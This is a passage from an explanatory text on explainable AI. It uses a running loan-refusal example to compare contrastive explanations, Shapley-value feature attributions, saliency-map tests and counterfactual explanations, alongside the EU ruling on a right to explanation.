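People also select from the causes of an event, and rarely want all of them. Sara has no interest in the computer's power supply, although the refusal depended on it. A contrast narrows the causes down but may leave several. If the neighbour had an income of 45 and savings of 20, either difference alone would have been enough to get Sara the loan, and the explainer would have to choose which to mention. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence such choices. Self-interest can influence them too, as when a bank always mentions savings and never postcode. The bank tells each applicant the truth but hides the part of its formula that they are most likely to object to.

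Miller also concludes that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. Most people told that "nine in ten applicants like you are refused" would still ask why. Another of Miller's conclusions is that explanation is social, meaning that the explainer adapts it to what the listener seems to believe already.

One experiment in Miller's review directly supports the claim about contrasts. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who watched two balls collide near a gate and judged what would have happened without the collision. The participants' eyes followed the path one ball would have taken. This is good evidence that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes, at least with simple physical events, but it doesn't show which alternative a loan applicant has in mind. Miller also concentrates on everyday explanations of particular facts, so the review is less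 useful to an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in general.

Later researchers have built the listener into their definitions. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. The owner of a smart coffee machine and the worker who maintains it belong to different target groups and may need different explanations of the same fault. The paper also proposes adding correctness to the definition. This matters because, as Yao (2021) points out in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Miller's criteria concern how an explainer presents information, and well-presented information can be inaccurate.

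### Different questions for different people

Yao's main complaint is that researchers treat explanation as one thing. Explanatory pluralism is the alternative view that there are several kinds of explanation, which serve different purposes and need different tests. Yao distinguishes four kinds, according to what a person could change by using them.

| Type | What it provides | What one can change | Example from the bank |
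|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanisms behind one output | The trained model | Sara's low income reduced her score |
| Expectation | The model's general behaviour | The design of the model | Another thousand in income always adds two points |
| Explication | An output in a form that a person can follow | The presentation | A letter gives Sara the reasons in plain language |
| Role | Grounds for using the model in this job | Rules and human oversight | A loan officer must review each refusal |

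The types depend on one another. A letter to Sara is useless if its reasons don't match what the model computed, so an explication depends on an accurate diagnosis. Yao compares diagnosis to reading an aircraft's flight recorder after a crash. The recorder shows the state of the plane, but investigators must also look at the crew, the maintenance and the regulations.

This pluralism is weaker than it first appears, because Yao derives all four types from Woodward's idea that causes are things we can manipulate. The types also differ in how much they explain. Diagnostic and expectation explanations explain different things, whereas an explication is a diagnosis made readable. A role explanation is closer to a justification. Knowing that an officer reviews refusals may reassure Sara, but it doesn't tell her why the model refused her.

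Zednik instead starts from the people involved, using an existing list of six roles around a machine learning system. At a bank, operators enter data and executors act on the output. Decision subjects, such as Sara, are the people the decisions affect, while data subjects are the past customers whose records trained the model. Creators build and maintain the system, and examiners check that it complies with the law.

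Zednik matches these roles to questions using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying vision. The computational level covers what a system does and why that suits its environment. Operators mostly need the "what", while executors, examiners and both kinds of subject mostly need the "why". The algorithmic level covers how the system turns inputs into outputs, and the implementational level covers where in the system this happens. Both questions matter mainly to creators.

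The scheme explains why a method can satisfy an engineer but not help an applicant. But a person's role doesn't determine what they ask. An examiner who suspects that a network has learned to infer ethnicity from other data may need to know how it works inside, and a developer whose own loan application is rejected will ask much the same questions as Sara.

### Ranking explanations by depth

We can compare two explanations with the same explanandum without knowing who is asking. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward call an explanation deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. It can do so by covering more cases or by being right about more of the cases it covers.

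Take eight applicants, one for each combination of an income of 40 or 45, savings of 10 or 20, and a favoured or unfavoured postcode. The model refuses only the applicant with Sara's figures. Here are three rules that someone might offer to explain her refusal:

| Rule | Covers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: with savings of 10 and no favoured postcode, approve if and only if income is at least 45 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
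| Wider: with no favoured postcode, approve if and only if 2 × income + savings is at least 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Income only: approve if and only if income is at least 45 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The wider rule is deeper than the narrow one because it is right about everything the narrow rule covers and about changes in savings too. This also makes it more useful to Sara, since the narrow rule cannot explain why the neighbour with savings of 25 succeeded. The income-only rule is harder to rank by depth. It is the broadest and gets more cases right than the wider rule, but it is wrong about three applicants, and comparing depth does not settle how many extra correct answers would make up for those mistakes.

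The bank's complete formula is better than all three rules, but a large network's complete function is too unwieldy to be useful. The abstractness of the variables also matters. One description is more abstract than another if it follows from the other but does not imply it. An income of exactly 40 implies an income below 45, so "her income was below 45" is the more abstract reason. It is also the better reason, because it correctly covers applicants with incomes of 41 or 42 and the same savings and postcode.

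An explanation can be too abstract. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was red" is a better explanation than "the card was scarlet". A still more abstract explanation is "the pigeon encountered a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to its brain". This would correctly cover more cases of pecking, but three of its four alternatives had nothing to do with this peck. The philosopher Thomas Blanchard therefore adds that a good explanation should be specific, meaning that it leaves out such irrelevant alternatives.

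### Virtues that conflict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a longer list of criteria for mechanistic interpretability. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that indicates truth, so their list is meant to hold for any audience. An explanation is accurate if it makes the observed data probable, and fruitful if it does the same for new data. It is unifying if it connects observations that would otherwise seem separate. It should also be simple, consistent and testable, and ideally appeal to general principles.

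Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit to E would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the complexity of E. An edit that improves the fit must therefore be worth the complexity it adds.

We can use the same quantity to weigh accuracy against simplicity when they conflict. The income-only rule is right about five of the eight applicants, so suppose it gives each prediction a probability of 5/8. Using logarithms to base 2, the first term is 5 log(5/8) + 3 log(3/8), or about −7.6. For the bank's formula, which predicts all eight decisions with certainty, the first term is 0. If we measure complexity in bits, the income-only rule scores higher whenever its description is more than 7.6 bits shorter. With 800 applicants in the same proportions, its description would have to be about 764 bits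 shorter, and the formula easily scores higher. The preferred explanation can therefore change with the amount of data, even though the model stays the same.

Different measures of simplicity can even conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A table of the bank's decisions for a million possible applicants is very long, but a very short program, the bank's formula, generates it.

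Simplicity is also a doubtful sign that an explanation of a trained network is true. For the network that has memorised some sums on a clock face, "it adds on a clock face" is a simple explanation that fits every sum the network has seen, but it is false. Testing the network on new sums would expose the error, so fruitfulness is the safer guide here.

### What the law requires

European law now provides a practical test of how far an explanation should adapt to its recipient. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted its assessment.

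EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The right is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

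The explanation must therefore suit its recipient, but it must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Woodward asks of an explanation.

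If the bank told Sara only that an income of 45 would have been enough, it would probably fall short, because the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. The bank would need to tell her about savings and postcode as well. It could not refuse just because its formula is a trade secret. It would have to show the protected information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the bank's interests against hers. The ruling leaves room for different explanations in other settings. As Zhong notes, neither data protection law nor the EU's AI Act requires the same kind of explanation for every AI output.

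### When explanations disagree

Two methods can appear to contradict each other when they are used to answer different questions. Sara's score is lower than the average applicant's mostly because of her income, but it is lower than that of the neighbour who has savings of 25 entirely because of her savings. Both results are correct and differ only in the contrast used. Methods such as SHAP commonly use the model's average output as the contrast, and a user who doesn't know this may read the method's scores as an answer to a different question.

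Other disagreements remain even when the question is explicit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams who examined how a neural network performed the same algorithmic task. Each team gave a seemingly valid account of the mechanism, but the two accounts were inconsistent. Both were answers to the question of how this model works, so pluralism cannot make them both true, and one or both must be wrong.

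When two explanations seem to conflict, it helps to write out what each one explains, what that is being contrasted with, and what kind of answer is wanted. If they still conflict, we should look for a change to the system whose effects they predict differently. With the bank's model, it will often be enough to alter an application and run it again. But two proposed mechanisms inside a network may predict the same output for every possible input, and then we can distinguish them only by intervening on the network's internal parts.

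## Does a feature's importance score show what caused the output?

Sara's credit score was 30 points below the average applicant's. Feature attribution assigned −20 points to her income, −5 to her savings and −5 to her postcode, and these numbers appear to show how much of the gap each input caused. They are easy to check because the bank's formula adds a separate term for each input. In most models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no obvious way to measure each one's contribution. SHAP calculates the contributions with a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

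### Sharing out a total

Imagine that the members of a group join it one at a time. Each member's contribution is the change in the group's earnings when they join, and it may depend on who is there already. A member's Shapley value is their average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. For a model, the inputs are the members and the output is the earnings. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

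φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. Here v(S) is what the model "would output" if we knew only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in that output when we also learn input i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always 1/2.

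Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. They are the only scores that do this and also treat interchangeable inputs alike, give zero to inputs that never change v, and, when we add two models together, equal the sum of the two models' scores. But they are unique only for a given v. The bank's program cannot run on an income alone, so we have to fill in the other fields with values from other applicants and average the results. The scores therefore depend on which applicants' values we use.

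### A feature the model ignores

Suppose a model returns its first input: f(x1, x2) = x1. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal and take each value half the time. We want to explain why the model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). If we know neither input, the expected output is 1/2. If we know x1, or both inputs, it is 1. What should the expected output be if we know only x2?

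The observational answer averages over the cases that match what we know. Every case with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so v({2}) = 1. The interventional answer sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from all the cases, whatever their x2. Half of them have x1 = 0, so v({2}) = 1/2. The scores are then:

| | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼ | ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼ |
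| Interventional | ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½ | ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

In each cell, the first term is the input's contribution when it comes first and the second is its contribution when it comes last. The observational method gives x2 as much credit as x1, although the model ignores x2. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, unless the inputs are independent, only the interventional method guarantees a score of zero for an ignored input.

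The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which argues that attribution is a causal problem. The paper points out that people's real characteristics may cause one another, but the entries typed into a program do not. So to work out what happens when we set some entries, we need to know only that the entries cause the output, not how applicants' characteristics affect one another. The remaining entries keep their usual distribution, which gives the interventional rule.

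Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v observationally. Because this definition is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to the interventional calculation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that researchers who tried to approximate the definition more closely were therefore making SHAP worse.

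They supported this with experiments on linear models, where the observational scores had larger errors. But they defined the correct score as an input's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what the interventional method computes for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two methods' scores can differ, and the case for the interventional method depends on the causal argument.

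### True to the model or true to the data?

Both inventors of SHAP later co-wrote *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which recommends interventional scores for explaining a particular model and observational scores for learning about the data behind it.

Their first case is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational importance score, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was inevitable for a model of this kind, because the interventional score is the change in the model's output when a feature is set to its average. The result still shows that the observational ranking would lead applicants to try to change features that the model doesn't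 use.

The second case uses gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and give the others no weight. If the model uses the wrong gene, the interventional method gives the true cause a score of zero. The observational method spreads the score across the group, and it identified more of the 40 genes than the interventional method did. But interventional scores did about as well when applied to a different linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

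Scores that are "true to the data" may not be true to the causes in the world. Spreading credit across correlated features puts more of the real causes on the list, but also features that are merely correlated with them, so the result is a shortlist to test by experiment. The simulation was also favourable, because the genes could cause the response but could not be effects of it. When an input is an effect of the outcome, observational scores can be badly misleading. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), eating a large breakfast seems to make diabetes less likely, because the breakfast could also explain a high glucose reading.

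Observational scores can even assign importance to a feature that is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received a share of the importance because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using this to detect a model that relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers left out, such as ethnicity. The score could raise suspicion, but it would be the same whether the model used waist size as a stand-in for body mass index or in its own right.

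### Inputs that cannot occur

To calculate the interventional scores for f(x1, x2) = x1, we had to run the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. In the bank example, if income and savings both depend on years in work, as in the equations from the first section, everyone with an income of 80 has savings of 30. But the interventional method would combine Sara's savings of 10 with someone else's income of 80. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* objects that such combinations generally lie far from the data. A weighted sum still gives sensible outputs for them, but a neural network's outputs may reflect nothing it learned from real cases.

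The models x1, x2 and x1 × x2 give the same output for every case in the data, and for the input (1, 1) the observational method gives both features a score of 1/4 in all three models. The interventional scores are 1/2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1/2 for the second, and 1/4 and 1/4 for the third. The interventional method therefore reveals a real difference between the first two models, but that difference has never affected anybody. It would start to matter if the bank entered a market where the two features did not always have the same value, or if applicants learned to change one without the other.

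*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes filling in missing inputs only with values that could occur with the known ones. This is the observational rule, so x2 gets credit again. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* describes a trade-off between causality and "cotenability", meaning that the values could occur together. When two inputs always move together, no method can achieve both, because finding out which input the program uses requires changing one without the other.

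Anyone who wants to know how the program works should accept the impossible inputs, since the program can process them, but there is reason to object to them when the question is how it treats its actual applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the dispute continues and recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which kind they are.

### Causal Shapley values

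A third proposal is to intervene on people's real characteristics instead of the values entered into the program. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) defines v(S) as the model's expected output if we set the real characteristics in S and let the effects spread to the others.

Suppose the bank's form also asks for years in work, which the formula ignores. Years determine income and savings as before, the average applicant has worked fifteen years, and postcode is unrelated to the rest. Sara has worked ten. Her scores are:

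| Feature | Interventional | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in work | 0 | −8.3 | −12.5 |
| Income | −20 | −8.3 | −10 |
| Savings | −5 | −8.3 | −2.5 |
| Postcode | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each column adds up to −30, apart from rounding. In the observational column, years, income and savings get equal credit because knowing any one of them reveals the other two.

The causal score for years is the average of their contributions over the six orders in which years, income and savings can be set. In the two orders that start with years, setting years to ten lowers the expected credit score by 25, through both income and savings. If income is set first, then years, then savings, years can act only through savings and contribute −5. If savings are set first, then years, then income, years can act only through income and contribute −20. In the last two orders, income and savings are both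 set before years, so years contribute nothing. The average is −75/6 = −12.5.

Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect, because years influence the output only through other features. They object that the usual interventional scores leave out such root causes, which people tend to care about. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals in Washington for two days in 2012, both at about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. The interventional scores are similar for both days and attribute the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal scores also attribute part of each prediction to the season, which makes 13 degrees cool for October and warm for December.

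This does not refute Janzing and colleagues, because the two methods explain different things. The interventional score of 0 correctly shows that typing a larger number into the years-in-work field would not help Sara. The causal score reflects the extra income and savings she would have had if she had actually worked longer. An auditor who used the causal column to check whether the program uses years in work would get the wrong answer.

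Causal Shapley values also require knowledge that the data may not contain. In the earlier example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x1. The causal score of x2 is 1/4 if x2 causes x1, but 0 if x1 causes x2 or something else causes both, even though the data and the model are the same in every case. Heskes and colleagues ask users to supply a rough causal order of the features, and to say whether any remaining correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead uses an algorithm that infers causal structure from data, but in this example no algorithm could determine which feature causes the other from the values of x1 and x2 alone.

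Some recent work divides the real outcome among the features, instead of the model's output. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) gives "Prescribing prednisone decreased reported pain by two marks" as an example of the kind of statement such scores support. This is a medical claim and needs the same evidence as any other. *CAS* (2026), which proposes another such score, lists the conditions for making these claims. In the prednisone example, these include that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets the drug and how much pain they report, and that every relevant group includes some people who took the drug and some who did not.

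### Saliency maps and their tests

Researchers long judged image attributions partly by eye. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with a slight change in each pixel. Other methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these cleaner maps still depended on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after.

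Simple gradient maps changed when the network lost everything it had learned, as they should. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

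The test exposed methods that could not have been explaining the model, but passing it proves little. A method that attached each of the bank's weights to the wrong input would pass, because new weights would still change its scores. Researchers have also criticised the test's design, for instance in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Some still use it alongside other tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to several methods and found that one ranked the pixels almost identically after the weights in the network's last three layers were randomised.

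Later tests came closer to causal experiments by removing pixels and measuring how the output changed. If a map highlights the pixels that matter, removing them should change the output more than removing others. But an image with a grey patch is another input unlike the training data, so the output may change because of the patch rather than the loss of what it covers. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network on the altered images, and found that several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. However, retraining produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes later tests that replace pixels more realistically, but warns that results still depend on choices such as what replaces the pixels and how many change at once.

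### An impossibility theorem

Even when scores depend on the model, they may not show how its output would change if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

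Suppose a model's only input is income, its output is 90 at an income of 40, and its average output is 120. By completeness, income must get a score of 90 − 120 = −30. Near 40, the output could rise with income, fall or stay flat, because in each case the outputs at distant incomes could still bring the average to 120. A person who sees only the −30 therefore cannot tell whether a slightly higher income would raise the output.

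The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. Some of the cases that make up the average must lie outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. The model must also come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Now take any test that uses only the scores to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it, and its specificity is the same for the first. The theorem states that

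specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin.

This worst-case result shows that the scores cannot guarantee a correct answer for every model in the class, but they might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied single features and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting these results in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

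All these methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes in the input. The theorem does not cover observational Shapley values for correlated inputs, because they are not linear in the required sense. This is no advantage, since with a single input they equal the interventional values and the −30 is just as uninformative.

Scores for groups of features may also do better than individual scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and gives a positive result for groups. In Sara's table, the three methods disagree about years, income and savings separately, but all give these features a combined score of −25.

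A user can also skip the scores and test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. This guarantee requires a limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. On most models, 20,000 runs take little time.

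### What a score allows one to say

If a feature's exact interventional score is not zero, then some change to that input, with the other inputs held at some values, changes the output. The input is therefore a direct cause of the output by Woodward's definition, relative to the model's other inputs. An observational score supports only the claim that the feature carries information about the output.

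Even an exact interventional score may not identify a cause of a particular output. Suppose a model returns 1 for people who have both a job and a bank account, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a job, and half of those with a job and half of those without one have an account. For someone with a job but no account, the job gets a score of +1/8, because having a job raises the expected output when account status is unknown. Yet the model returns 0 for this person with or without the job.

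A score of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the output. An applicant with the average income gets an importance score of 2 × (50 − 50) = 0 for income, although a higher income would raise their credit score. *Null importance* (2026) points out that zeros can also arise when an input's positive and negative contributions cancel. A zero for one applicant's postcode therefore doesn't show that the model ignores postcode.

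We can draw stronger conclusions from the size of a score only if we know more about the model. If Sara knows that the bank uses a weighted sum and that the average income is 50, she can divide −20 by 40 − 50 to get the weight of 2. She then has a generalization she can use to predict the effect of other incomes, as Woodward's account requires. Without that knowledge, she can't work out the effect of a raise from the −20, because it reflects how far her income is from the average.

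In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) say that SHAP can sometimes identify potential causes, which people must then confirm by other means. For the bank's program, one rerun with a changed entry is enough to confirm a potential cause.

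## Does a counterfactual explanation identify the causes of a decision?

A counterfactual explanation gives the result of rerunning a model with one or more entries changed, for instance that Sara would have got the loan with an income of 45. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without having to follow the model's internal logic.

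### Searching for the smallest change

Three single changes would each have got Sara the loan: 5 more in income, 10 more in savings, or a favoured postcode. Wachter and colleagues look for the change that stays closest to the person's actual data. If f is the model, x the actual input and y′ the output we want, they find an alternative input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ of: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

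The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between x′ and x. In practice, one finds the best x′ for a low λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Software that trains a model by adjusting its weights on fixed data can also run this search, which adjusts x′ and keeps the weights fixed.

The distance they suggest is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

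MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To get it, we find the feature's median, measure how far each person's value is from it, and take the median of those distances. A change of five thousand in income then counts as small if incomes vary widely and large if nearly everybody earns the same. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

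Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 5 for savings, and we want a score of 100. With λ = 0.01, the best x′ has an income of 43.75 and scores only 97.5, because the penalty for missing the target is too weak to justify a larger change. With λ = 1, the score is about 99.98. As λ grows, the solution approaches an income of 45, at a distance of 5/10 = 0.5. Adding 10 to savings instead gives a distance of 10/5 = 2. Half of all applicants have a postcode of 0 and half have 1, so the median is 0.5, everyone is 0.5 away from it, and the MAD is 0.5. Changing postcode therefore gives a distance of 1/0.5 = 2. The income change has the smallest distance, so it is the explanation Sara receives.

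She would hear something else if the other applicants were different:

| MAD among applicants | 5 more income | 10 more savings | Other postcode | What Sara hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 10, savings 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | An income of 45 would have been enough |
| Income 2, savings 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Savings of 20 would have been enough |
| Income 2, savings 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | A favoured postcode would have been enough |

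The bank's formula and Sara's data are the same in every row. All three statements are true, but the choice among them depends on how much other applicants' data vary, and that variation did not affect the bank's decision to refuse her.

Sometimes the measure doesn't work at all. If only 40 per cent of applicants lived in favoured areas, the median postcode would be 0, and because most applicants would be at the median, the MAD would also be 0. The measure divides by the MAD, so somebody at the bank would have to choose a replacement value for postcode by hand. If they chose a small enough value, no explanation would ever mention postcode.

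### Causes that the explanation leaves out

The philosopher Sam Baron imagines a bank that deliberately designs its distance measure so that a change of race always counts as a larger change than any other that would reverse the decision. The bank's explanations are then all true, but they never mention race.

An explanation can also leave out a cause for well-meant reasons. Some versions of the method allow only actionable changes, which are changes the person could make. This is sensible for advice, since nobody can become younger and few people can easily move house. But the features people can't change are often the ones they have most reason to complain about. Sara's postcode was a cause of her refusal by Woodward's definition, because changing it while her income and savings stay the same reverses the decision. A bank that treats postcode as unactionable would leave it out of her explanation.

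Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data that tend to produce models biased against Black students. They then looked for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average prediction. For the two Black students, the closest counterfactual changed both exam score and race. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, although the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

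They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. One can look for these by starting the search from different random points. With a complicated network, different starts may well lead to different solutions, but with the bank's formula, the objective has a single lowest point when we vary Sara's income and savings. Every successful search therefore ends near an income of 45, and none finds the alternative of saving more.

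### True counterfactuals that are not causal

A counterfactual may also be true without identifying a cause. Baron gives several examples. A diamond would not be hard if its molecules were not in a tight lattice, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. You can't write "party" without writing "a", but writing the "a" doesn't cause you to write the word. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had other factors, but numbers don't cause anything. Or suppose the bank had refused nobody on the day Sara applied. Then it would not have refused Sara, but the fact that it refused somebody did not cause her refusal, because her refusal is one of the things that made that fact true.

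David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals, used two restrictions to exclude such cases. First, cause and effect must be separate events, which rules out all the examples above. Second, "if A had not happened, B would not have happened" is true if B fails to happen in the possible worlds without A that are most similar to ours, meaning those that keep our laws of nature and particular facts as far as possible. Typically, such a world matches ours until just before A, when a small "miracle" prevents A. This is meant to stop us reasoning backwards from effects to causes. For example, in a world that matches ours until just before the bank's decision, Sara's income is still 40, so it is false that her income would have been higher if she had got the loan.

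Baron reports a consensus among philosophers that even Lewis's restrictions let in some non-causal counterfactuals. This is one reason to prefer Woodward's approach, which is based on what would happen under an intervention. Wachter and colleagues borrow the phrase "closest possible world" from Lewis, but note that their procedure is more like Pearl's interventions than Lewis's miracles. They use the distance measure only to choose which successful interventions to report.

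### Baron's test

Baron asks whether the method can have either basic causal certification, a guarantee that it always provides genuine information about causes, or complete causal certification, a guarantee that it never leaves a cause out. To check, Baron applies Woodward's definition to the model's inputs, holding the inputs we don't change at the person's actual values.

A counterfactual that changes a single input passes the basic test immediately, but many counterfactuals change several inputs at once. The bank might tell Sara that an income of 43 and savings of 14 would have been enough (86 + 14 = 100), although neither change would have been enough alone. Baron treats the pair as one variable, which changes from (40, 10) to (43, 14). This change reverses the decision, so the pair is a cause. We can group inputs this way for any counterfactual, so every counterfactual identifies some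 cause.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Sara would also have got the loan with an income of 45 and a different surname. If we treat income and surname as one variable, we can set it to reverse the decision, so on a literal reading of the test her surname is part of a cause. To avoid this, we should require that no smaller set of the changes would have reversed the decision. The closest counterfactual meets this requirement because an unnecessary change adds distance, but a search that stops before finding the closest one may return a counterfactual that does not.

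The method fails the completeness test because it reports only the closest changes. In the first row of the table, Sara isn't told that her savings and postcode were also causes. She may not need to know this if she only wants to find out how to get a loan, but she does if she suspects that the bank uses postcodes to avoid lending to an ethnic group. Under the EU judgment on automated decisions, she should be able to understand which of her data the bank used.

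Some causes are even easier to miss because they work only in combination. If a favoured postcode were worth 6 points instead of 10, it would have raised Sara's score only to 96, but it would also have lowered the income she needed from 45 to 42. Baron calls such a factor part of a cause, and points out that race could play this role in a lending model.

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first contains every input or group of inputs that caused the decision, with a guarantee that the list is complete. It could be a searchable database, so nobody has to read it all. The second contains the usual counterfactuals, chosen to be practical. People could use the first list to understand and contest a decision, and the second to plan what to do next.

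Separating the two purposes makes sense, since a list of causes can hardly be both complete and short enough to act on. However, it is hard to guarantee that the list is complete. One successful rerun can show that something is a cause, but to show that there are no other causes we have to rule out every combination of inputs. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 groups, and if each input has ten possible values there are 10²⁰ possible applications to check. Baron accepts that somebody would still have to show that the computation is feasible. Anyone who can read the bank's formula could guarantee completeness without any reruns, but counterfactual explanations were supposed to spare us from looking inside the model.

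People who contest a decision often have a particular input in mind, which makes the task much easier. One rerun shows whether a different postcode would have got Sara the loan, and a few more show whether it would have lowered the income she needed. A right to request such tests would give her most of what she needs from Baron's first list.

### Two reasons, each of them enough

Suppose another bank refuses anyone who has a past default or an income under 30. Omar has a past default and an income of 25, and the bank refuses him. The simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The bank would still have refused Omar without the default, because of his income, and it would still have refused him with an income of 30, because of the default. So by this test, neither fact caused the refusal.

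Woodward's definition of a direct cause gives a different answer, because it lets us hold the other variables at any values we like. At an income of 40, a default changes the decision from approval to refusal, so whether someone has defaulted is a cause of the bank's decisions. This tells us what the rule can respond to, but not what was responsible for the decision about Omar, which is a question about what philosophers call actual causation.

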